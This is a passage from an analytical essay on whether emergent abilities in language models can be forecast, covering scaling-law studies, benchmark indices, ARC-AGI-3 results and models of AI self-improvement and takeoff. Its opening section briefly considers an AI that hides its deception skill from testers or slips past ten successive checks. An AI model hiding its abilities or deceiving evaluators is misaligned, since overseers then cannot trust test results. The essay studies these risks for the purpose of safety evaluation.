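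He used the critique to support this, comparing a ten-digit answer to a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. He also argued that the history of AI had been smoother than it looked. Long before ChatGPT surprised the public, people who followed the field saw GPT-3 as one point on a continuous line of language models. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, a leading Go professional, came after many years of gradual progress.

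AlphaGo is a poor example for him, since even Christiano accepted in 2021 that it was a leap for Go programs. GPT-3 is a better example, but only of loss falling smoothly.

The combination lock example can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a harmful deception succeeds only if an AI gets past ten independent checks. A modest improvement on each check can then turn frequent failure into frequent success. Measuring the AI's success rate on each check separately will give some warning, but someone who waits for successful deceptions will see few at first and then many.

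A scaling curve plots performance against model size or compute, so it doesn't show how long an improvement takes. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and came out little more than a year later. An ability that improves smoothly across a hundredfold range of size can therefore go from useless to strong in a single release. To conclude from "gradual" progress that there is "plenty of time", Ng would need an estimate of how fast developers scale up their models, and his letter doesn't give one.

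His comparison with children may also make deception look easier to notice than it is. Small children try to deceive long before they can succeed, so parents see many failures. A weak AI, as Yudkowsky had argued, might have no reason to try. Developers can partly address this by telling models to deceive someone in a game, which measures their skill even if they wouldn't use it unprompted. But a model that is good at deception might also hide how good it is. The third premise is therefore weaker for deception than for arithmetic, where answers are right or wrong and testers have less reason to suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming.

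Ng's confidence depended on people continuing to monitor their systems and carrying out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. With that condition, the letter is a reasonable argument for regular testing. It gives much less support to his claim that fears of an AI-caused doomsday will remain science fiction, because tests prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. If Steinhardt was right that institutions often respond more slowly than new abilities spread, even an ability that improves gradually and visibly could spread before governments acted.

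## Can sharp gains be predicted before they happen?

Researchers have predicted some large gains, but only on tests that already existed. Nobody has shown a way to forecast an ability that no one has thought to test. When small models occasionally succeed at a test, a developer can sometimes forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. When small models do no better than guessing, the best confirmed forecasts have reached only models trained with about four times as much compute.

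People use the word "predict" to mean three different things. Curve fitting means finding a smooth formula that matches existing results, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did for GPT-3's arithmetic. It can show that an ability improved steadily, but the formula may fail on the next model. Benchmark forecasting means fitting the formula only to weaker models, then checking it against a stronger one on the same test. Forecasting an unmeasured ability means stating the scale at which models will be able to do something nobody has tested yet.

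A benchmark forecast is most convincing when the forecaster commits to it before anyone has seen the stronger model's result. Many researchers run a backtest instead. They set aside the strongest existing models, fit a curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the stronger models' results. This costs much less than training a new model, but the researchers often know what those results look like, which can influence their choice of formula.

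### GPT-4's coding score

HumanEval is a set of programming problems that each ask for a short Python function, which a computer runs to check that it works. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's pass rate, the share of its attempts that work, from models trained with at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company registered its forecasts before training finished and used only information from before training began.

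The forecast relied on a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. Suppose the left-hand side is 4.6 for a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 1 per cent. If it halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the next three models have typical pass rates of about 10, 32 and 56 per cent. On an ordinary graph this looks like a steep rise from almost nothing. A forecaster could still predict it by measuring several small models that succeed about once in a hundred attempts or less often.

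OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. These forecasts are the best evidence that a developer can predict a useful skill a long way ahead, because OpenAI committed to them in advance and GPT-4 used far more compute than the smaller models.

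The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore excludes problems that the smaller models never solve, where an ability might appear suddenly. The method also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which can give a different picture from the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 1 per cent of the time and another 81 per cent, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9 per cent, while the ordinary average is 41 per cent. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

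OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, and the trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict.

### Measuring very rare successes

A test of a few hundred questions can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts. To measure such rare successes, Hu, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere introduced PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). The procedure keeps sampling answers to a question until one or two are right, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. If the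 first correct answer comes on the 500th attempt, the estimate is 0.2 per cent. The researchers usually capped the number of attempts at 100,000.

Researchers trained two series of models, with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Within each series, they fitted curves to the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the largest model's success rate. One method fitted a single curve to the whole test. The other fitted a curve to each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models almost never got right.

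| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasised the first row, where the prediction from separate curves was off by only 0.05 per cent of the true figure. On Emoji Movie, a standard example of emergence, the same method's prediction was 19 per cent too high, and the simpler method came closer. A forecaster would need to know beforehand which method would be more accurate for a given task.

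Hu and colleagues say their method can produce the forecast before the larger model's training starts. But the forecast did not extend far beyond the smaller models. They trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model needed only about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion one. Even the largest model was right on Emoji Movie only about once in 400 attempts. They had therefore forecast a small rise in the apparently flat part of the curve, well before the task would look emergent on an ordinary test.

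PassUntil also revealed abilities that don't follow the formula. On eight BIG-bench tasks, models had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. On five, success rose faster and faster compared with the standard curve, a pattern Hu and colleagues called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge the trend.

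Errors that compound over several steps, a common explanation for emergence, don't easily explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the standard curve, success on the whole task can't accelerate relative to that curve. Improvement on the easy steps speeds up overall success at first, but then the hardest step limits it. They suggested instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for solving the same problem. One works better in small models, while the other improves faster with size and eventually takes over. A curve fitted while the first mechanism is dominant would give no warning of the second.

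This challenges the view that finer measurement will make every jump predictable, but the evidence is weak. Each task had only 20 test questions, and the researchers fitted the two-mechanism curve after seeing the results. They described their check of the explanation as superficial.

### Forecasting one test from others

Developers often release only three to five models of the same design, which is too few to show the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from 77 public models in 21 families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so the researchers compared models by their scores on standard benchmarks rather than by compute.

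The researchers found that three numbers captured about 97 per cent of the variation in those scores. The first was roughly a model's general ability and accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation by itself. The second emphasised reasoning and the third programming. To forecast results on a new test, they put a weighted sum of the three numbers into an S-shaped curve, choosing the weights that best fitted the weaker models' results.

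They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the language tasks, they fitted the curve to models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used to train Meta's smallest Llama 2 model. For arithmetic, they used a quarter of that limit because too many models below the original limit were already close to perfect. The curves were smooth and S-shaped, and they gave accurate forecasts for the stronger models, even though the weaker models' results were often only slightly above chance.

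Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The formulas still worked, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 450 times the compute limit for the language tasks. This is much stronger evidence than a backtest because the researchers could not have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't yet exist.

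But the formulas need the new model's scores on other benchmarks, which exist only after it has been trained. The September check therefore showed that people can infer one score from others. To forecast an untrained model's performance, a developer would first have to forecast its standard benchmark scores from compute, then convert them with the formulas. This is plausible because Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the combined measure of general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Their forecasts were much worse when they used compute alone to compare models across families.

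The same approach worked in backtests of two things that many people had expected to be harder to predict. One was the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics problems, which Wei and colleagues had counted as emergent. The other was performance on agent benchmarks, where a model completes a task through a series of actions. Ruan and colleagues set aside the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, and forecast their agent scores from weaker ones. Programming ability had a large weight in these forecasts. Ruan and colleagues can't say how far ahead in compute they were forecasting, because GPT-4's compute is secret.

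### When small models only guess

PassUntil can't help with multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty of predicting scores on these tests to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options, and found a similar pattern across twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They suggested forecasting those probabilities too, but they measured how closely existing models' scores followed compute and did not forecast a stronger model's scores.

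Du and colleagues found that the loss threshold of about 2.2 for two broad exams also applied to school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On eight easier tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. All stayed close to chance on the exams and the mathematics, so their scores showed no upward trend from which to predict later gains.

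Once a loss threshold is known, a developer could use a scaling law to forecast when a similar model would cross it, because models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores in Du and colleagues' experiments. But the researchers found their threshold of 2.2 by looking at models that had already crossed it, so they fitted it to existing results rather than predicting it. The number also applies only to their mixture of training text and their tokenizer. A developer who changed either would have to find the threshold again.

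A flat average can hide opposite trends on different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 existing models and sorted questions by difficulty, based on how well smaller models answered them. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. The early changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed nearly flat until about the model size where performance on the easy questions began to improve again, and then it rose sharply.

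One physics question asks where heat *doesn't* flow from. Small models tended to choose the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that a somewhat larger model can do worse on such questions because it is better at answering the question without the negation. At still larger sizes, models take the negation into account and the trend reverses.

Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, this forecast captured the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed it. They also tested the method on arithmetic and Persian questions. However, these were backtests that relied on a good deal of hindsight. Wu and Lo set each threshold by hand after looking at where accuracy rose, and they chose the curves for easy and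 hard questions after seeing their shapes. Someone who had only the flat part of the curve wouldn't know where the threshold was, or whether there was one.

They objected that earlier forecasts of emergent tasks, including Ruan's, usually relied on some models that had already begun to improve. This matters because the start of a rise is much more informative than a flat line. The objection may not apply to every task. For the Persian questions, Ruan's limit of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP was less than half the threshold of about 2 × 10²³ that Wu and Lo chose for the same test. However, efficiently trained models might have started to improve with less compute.

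Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed the flat curve more directly in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took models that could only guess at a task and trained them further on it to bring out improvement.

1. Take models that score at chance and fine-tune them on different numbers of examples of the task.
2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which fine-tuned models begin to beat chance. With more examples, weaker models can do it.
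3. Fit a curve to show how this starting point moves as the number of examples falls.
4. Extend the curve to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which models should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

For the curve in the third step, the researchers used

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and k, a and c are constants.

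Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The smallest model stayed at or near chance on four benchmarks throughout its training, while the two larger ones eventually did better. Using only saved versions of the smallest model, the method predicted the loss at which improvement would begin on all four benchmarks to within 0.1 units. The researchers then removed the later versions to see how early the method would have worked. It succeeded with models trained on about 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school mathematics, 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. On the mathematics test, one forecast failed even though another made from less compute had succeeded.

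This is good evidence that a gain can be predicted while scores are still flat. But the method only predicts up to four times ahead in compute, so if a developer trains each new flagship with ten times the compute of the last, it won't show what the next one can do. Snell and colleagues contrast their range with the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast, which started from models that already had some success.

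The researchers also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded only 0.16 per cent of the time. They estimated that performance would begin to improve in a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because nobody had trained a Llama 2 model that large. Testing a larger model trained on different text wouldn't settle the question either, since the estimate applies only to models trained on Llama 2's data.

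### How often the curves hold

Successful forecasts can mislead if researchers mostly study tasks whose scores follow smooth trends. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores followed a simple, smooth function of loss on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy.

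The 39 per cent figure measures how well curves fitted existing results, not how often forecasts succeeded. A more flexible formula might fit more tasks but could be less reliable when extended to larger models. The other 61 per cent of tasks include every kind of irregularity, so the study doesn't show that they all have sudden jumps.

Small changes in an experiment could alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's work and another study, and found different trends on three of them. Scores on a test of common sense changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in the study whose models covered a narrow range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets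 seemed better for a task. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve from someone else's models will apply to its own.

Averages across many tasks are easier to forecast than results on single tasks. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's group found clearer trends in dozens of benchmarks combined than in individual ones. This agrees with Ganguli's comparison between seasons and daily weather, but a predictable average gives little reassurance about a single dangerous skill.

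Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extrapolate in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this on tasks where a model produces its own answer. The researchers repeatedly removed the larger models from the data and used the rest to forecast the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute. For the models and benchmark they analysed, forecasts were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's thousandfold forecast may therefore be close to the best case, since the company designed its training to behave predictably and left out the hardest problems.

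Chance during training may also limit prediction. Training starts from random values that depend on a seed. Suppose ten models of the same size differ only in their seed, and three learn a task and score 80 per cent while the other seven score 5 per cent. The average is 27.5 per cent, but no model scores near it.

If the share of training runs that produce an ability rises gradually with model size, average performance improves smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A researcher who trains one model at each size may then see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck. A developer who can afford only one large run would need a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that the model will learn the task. Snell and colleagues' range for APPS mostly reflects uncertainty about the fitted curve, and it came from one model of each size. To learn how much luck matters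 in large models, developers would have to repeat very expensive runs.

The table compares the studies by how far ahead they looked and when they made their forecasts.

| Study | Kind of prediction | Reach in compute | Made before the stronger model's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding problems | Benchmark forecast | About 1,000 times | Yes, registered during training |
| Hu and colleagues, code and two BIG-bench tasks | Benchmark forecast | About 2.6 times | Yes, by their account |
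| Hu and colleagues, unusual patterns | Curve fitting | None | No |
| Du and colleagues, loss thresholds | Curve fitting | None | No |
| Ruan and colleagues, four emergent tasks | Benchmark forecast | Up to about 450 times, using the stronger model's other scores | Formula published before the newer models |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, multiple choice | Analysis of existing results | None | No |
| Wu and Lo, easy and hard questions | Benchmark forecast | From below about 3 × 10²² FLOP to larger existing models, on MMLU | No, backtest |
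| Snell and colleagues, four benchmarks | Benchmark forecast | 1.9 to 4.3 times | No, backtest |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | Benchmark forecast | About 4.6 times the parameters | Yes, but unchecked |
| Lourie and colleagues, 46 tasks | Curve fitting | None | No |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Benchmark forecast | About 100 times | No, backtest |

### Abilities that nobody has tested

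Every forecast in the table starts from an existing test and the results of models already evaluated on it. Gwern challenged Barnett to find anyone who, in 2018, had forecast when models would learn tasks from a few examples. That forecast would have been harder, because the forecaster would have had to think of the ability, decide how to measure it, and find some trace of it in the small models of the time.

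Ruan's three measures of ability summarise much of what models can do, but they don't solve this problem, because the weights for a new test come from models that have already taken it. Before the test is written, nobody can calculate whether it will depend mostly on programming, on reasoning or on something the existing benchmarks miss.

Another approach is to find a simpler task on which performance rises and falls with performance on the target task. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others in 2024 that used such proxy tasks. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable. This approach still requires naming the target ability and having evidence that the simpler task tracks it.

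Researchers can write a test for a danger that people can already name, such as hacking, and then try to forecast how models will score on it. If small models sometimes succeed, sampling them repeatedly may be enough. If they never do, fine-tuning might reveal an early signal, but the researchers would need examples of the dangerous task and would have to train a model to do it. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as an agent's work often does.

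Wei and colleagues were right that a sharp rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from the flat scores before it, but researchers have since found other evidence for forecasting, including rare successes, scores on related tests and the effects of fine-tuning. Barnett was therefore right to hope that some jumps would become predictable. Gwern's objection still applies to abilities the tests don't cover. A developer could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still release a model that can do something nobody thought to measure.

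## Would a sharp gain on a task mean a sudden takeoff?

Those who argued from emergent abilities to a sudden jump, and Ng, who argued that there was plenty of time, both treated the shape of a scaling curve as evidence about takeoff. They took a steep curve to suggest a sudden takeoff and a smooth curve to suggest a gradual one. But a scaling curve covers only one task and doesn't show calendar time. Human researchers also built the models on the curve using much the same methods throughout, whereas a takeoff may begin when AI starts to change those methods.

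### From compute to calendar time

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between its two largest versions, which took about 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is a 13.5-fold increase in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an article from a research group that tracks trends in AI, the compute behind the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a 13.5-fold increase takes

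log 13.5 / log 5 ≈ 1.6 years

This figure is calculated, and nobody observed such an interval. The two models belonged to one family, and OpenAI published their results together. The calculation shows only how long the rise would take if developers kept the same methods and increased compute steadily.

Other growth rates give very different answers. Epoch AI pointed out that the models that used the most compute were often not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Methods also improve, so the same amount of compute yields more ability each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that this gain is threefold a year for the first and largest stage of training, and another that it is tenfold a year for the whole process.

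| What grows | Growth per year | Time for a 13.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the best-performing models, 2023–2025 | Less than 1.6 times | About 6 years or longer |
| Compute of the most compute-intensive models | 5 times | 1.6 years |
| The same, with methods improving threefold a year | 15 times | Just under 1 year |
| The same, with methods improving tenfold a year | 50 times | 8 months |

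Methods don't improve at an even pace, either. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the initial training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals 1.4 years of growth, so a developer could get most of the effect of a 13.5-fold rise in compute by changing only the method.

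A rise that looks nearly vertical on a graph could take a year or two, which complicates both sides' arguments. That is hardly a sudden takeoff, but it also isn't much time for the slow-moving institutions that worried Steinhardt.

### Many sharp curves, one smooth total

Suppose developers release one model a year and test each on five tasks. Every task has a threshold, and the score jumps from 0 to 100 per cent when a model passes it. The average score depends on where the thresholds are.

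| Year | One task passes its threshold each year | All five share a threshold | As in the first case, but every task also needs planning, which arrives in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When tasks improve sharply at different points, average performance still rises steadily, as Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out. The average jumps only if many tasks improve at the same point, or if many depend on one missing ability. Sharp gains on many individual tasks are therefore weak evidence for a sudden takeoff unless something makes those gains happen together.

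Averaging can also hide a jump that matters. In the first case, an employer who needs all five tasks done has no use for the model until year 5, despite four years of steady improvement. If the value of AI depends on completing whole jobs, that value may rise more abruptly than the average score.

Researchers who combine benchmarks use a similar picture. For an index of mathematical ability in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers gave each question its own S-shaped curve:

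chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a is 5, that chance rises from about 8 to 92 per cent as θ goes from 0.5 below b to 0.5 above it. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average success rate still rises gradually with ability. But θ itself can jump, so that needs to be checked too.

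The broadest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. In an earlier analysis, it put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

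The record contains one sudden jump, which came with reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the four, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line began higher and rose two to three times as fast. In September 2024, the two lines for the Capabilities Index stood at about 137.3 and 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year.

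This looks like a mild version of the planning example, since the ability to work through a problem at length would help on many tests. But the fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent training at this kind of set-up, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so even the best evidence for a shared threshold comes from a cluster of related skills.

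### AI that speeds up its own development

People designed every model on GPT-3's scaling curve, so the curve can't show what happens when a model helps design the next one. Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement is therefore a separate reason to expect a fast takeoff, and it doesn't depend on sharp gains. Even if an AI's skill at research rose by the same small amount with each new model, progress would speed up if each model shortened the wait for its successor.

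Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, worked out how strong this feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

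(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort had both roughly tripled each year, which gives 1. For the third term they used the Epoch index, which rises by about 7 points each time training compute triples, and assumed that better algorithms count the same as more compute. That gives 6.5 in the units of their formula. Almost no data exist for the middle term, so they calculated how large it must be for the product of the three terms to exceed 1. An extra index point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

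To see how close the industry was to the threshold of a 15 per cent productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and the researchers thought fourfold was very likely an overestimate. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

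*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The paper compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a first improvement of 10 units leads to another of 6, then 3.6 and so on, the total levels off at 25. If each improvement is instead 1.1 times the one before, the gains keep growing. Yudkowsky had this threshold between shrinking and growing improvements in mind in 2021 when he compared general intelligence to a nuclear pile, but the paper applies it to the whole process of research rather than to the design of a mind.

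In this second model, the threshold need not fall at any particular level of ability. Feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. A scaling curve, whether steep or smooth, is therefore poor evidence of which side of the threshold AI is on.

The 15 per cent threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also cite an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if nothing else changed. The estimate of 9 per cent would then exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and there are signs of such growth too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR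 (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the nine economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve. One piece of their evidence is a test in *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic was judging its own product, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

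An acceleration could also start and then stall. If a training run spends five days on each of two processes and AI can improve only one, making that process ten times as fast cuts the run from 10 days to 5.5, and making it instantaneous cuts it only to 5. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. Shortages of good training data or chips for experiments could have the same effect, as could a lack of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

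A sharp gain could matter a lot in this setting if it removed the bottleneck. If AI could do every part of research except choosing which experiments to run, a sudden improvement in that skill might strengthen the feedback more than large gains everywhere else. This is similar to the planning example, with research in place of the five tasks. The improvement would matter more because the rest of the research depended on that skill than because its curve was steep.

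### A test that leapt and an index that didn't

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a test on which AI scores soon made one of the most abrupt jumps in the field. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

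| Date of result | Best model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 161.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Released after Epoch AI's data of 1 September |

The second score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold between the first two models, which were released five and a half months apart. Over the same period, the Epoch index rose by 6.6 points, a rate of about 14 points a year, and Opus 5 was slightly below the index's trend line for its release date. These results illustrate the averaging argument: a model can make a very large gain on one test while its overall ability remains close to the trend.

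The three scores can't be read as a scaling curve, which requires models that differ in size or compute and in little else. These models came from two companies that published neither their training compute nor their full methods. The models may differ in training text, the problems they practised on and how much they reason before each move. The scores can only be plotted against date, and a rise over six months doesn't show whether the ability would appear over a narrow or a wide range of scale.

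Scores also depend on how the test is run. A harness is the program that passes information between a model and a game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, using features that OpenAI designed, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9 per cent with the second harness, but from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard one, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a change of metric, a change of harness alters what the model can do, but it can produce a sharp gain without any new training.

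ARC-AGI-1, an older version of the test, appeared in 2019, and for five years language models made little progress on it however large they became. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first well-known reasoning models. According to ARC Prize, models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. On Word in Context, by contrast, a larger model of much the same design had been enough to end the flat curve. People looking at a flat curve therefore can't tell in advance whether progress will require more scale or a new idea.

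### Was either record a discontinuity?

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early some progress arrives, and counts ten years as moderate. On the Epoch index, reasoning models brought roughly nine months of progress at once and made later progress faster. By June 2026 the best model was nearly 19 points above the earlier trend, or about three years ahead of it, but more than a dozen successive models had contributed to that lead. The index therefore contains no discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

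ARC-AGI-3 scores can't properly be compared with an earlier trend, because nobody had scored models on the benchmark before 2026. A rough trend line from March to July rises by about 7 points a month. GPT-6 Astra then gained more than 32 points in about six weeks, which puts it about three months ahead of that line. This estimate means little because the line is based on only two scores. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do, but declined to call it artificial general intelligence.

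The ten-year standard may also be too high for AI. At the current rate, two years of progress is 28 index points, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If a company gained that much in a single release, its competitors and regulators would have good reason to call it sudden, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

Neither benchmark is direct evidence on Christiano's test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and the economic effects so far are far too small to settle it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Gains of that size are compatible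 both with a slow takeoff that has yet to start and with Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy would look normal until very late.

The best remaining evidence for the continuity view is that the broad index stayed on its trend line while scores on individual tests jumped. The index also fits Christiano's account of competition, because several companies have traded the lead and none has pulled years ahead. The largest change of method since GPT-4 initially raised the index by less than a year's worth of progress. Anyone who expects a jump of many years has to explain why the next change would be so much larger.

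Proponents of the discontinuity view can answer that the index rose in a straight line because its inputs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the largest AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. People supplied that growth, so if AI becomes the main source of research effort, the past trend will not be much of a guide to how fast the index will rise. This argument does not depend on emergent abilities and would apply even if every scaling curve turned out to be smooth.

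It is also easier to test than an analogy with chimpanzees. The test requires knowing how much research an extra index point adds, which only AI companies can measure. Cunningham and colleagues asked the companies to run trials to measure how much each model improvement adds to researchers' productivity. They also asked them to publish how much computing power their AI research assistants use, because they found no public figures for this.

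## What did each reading mean for AI policy, and how has it held up?

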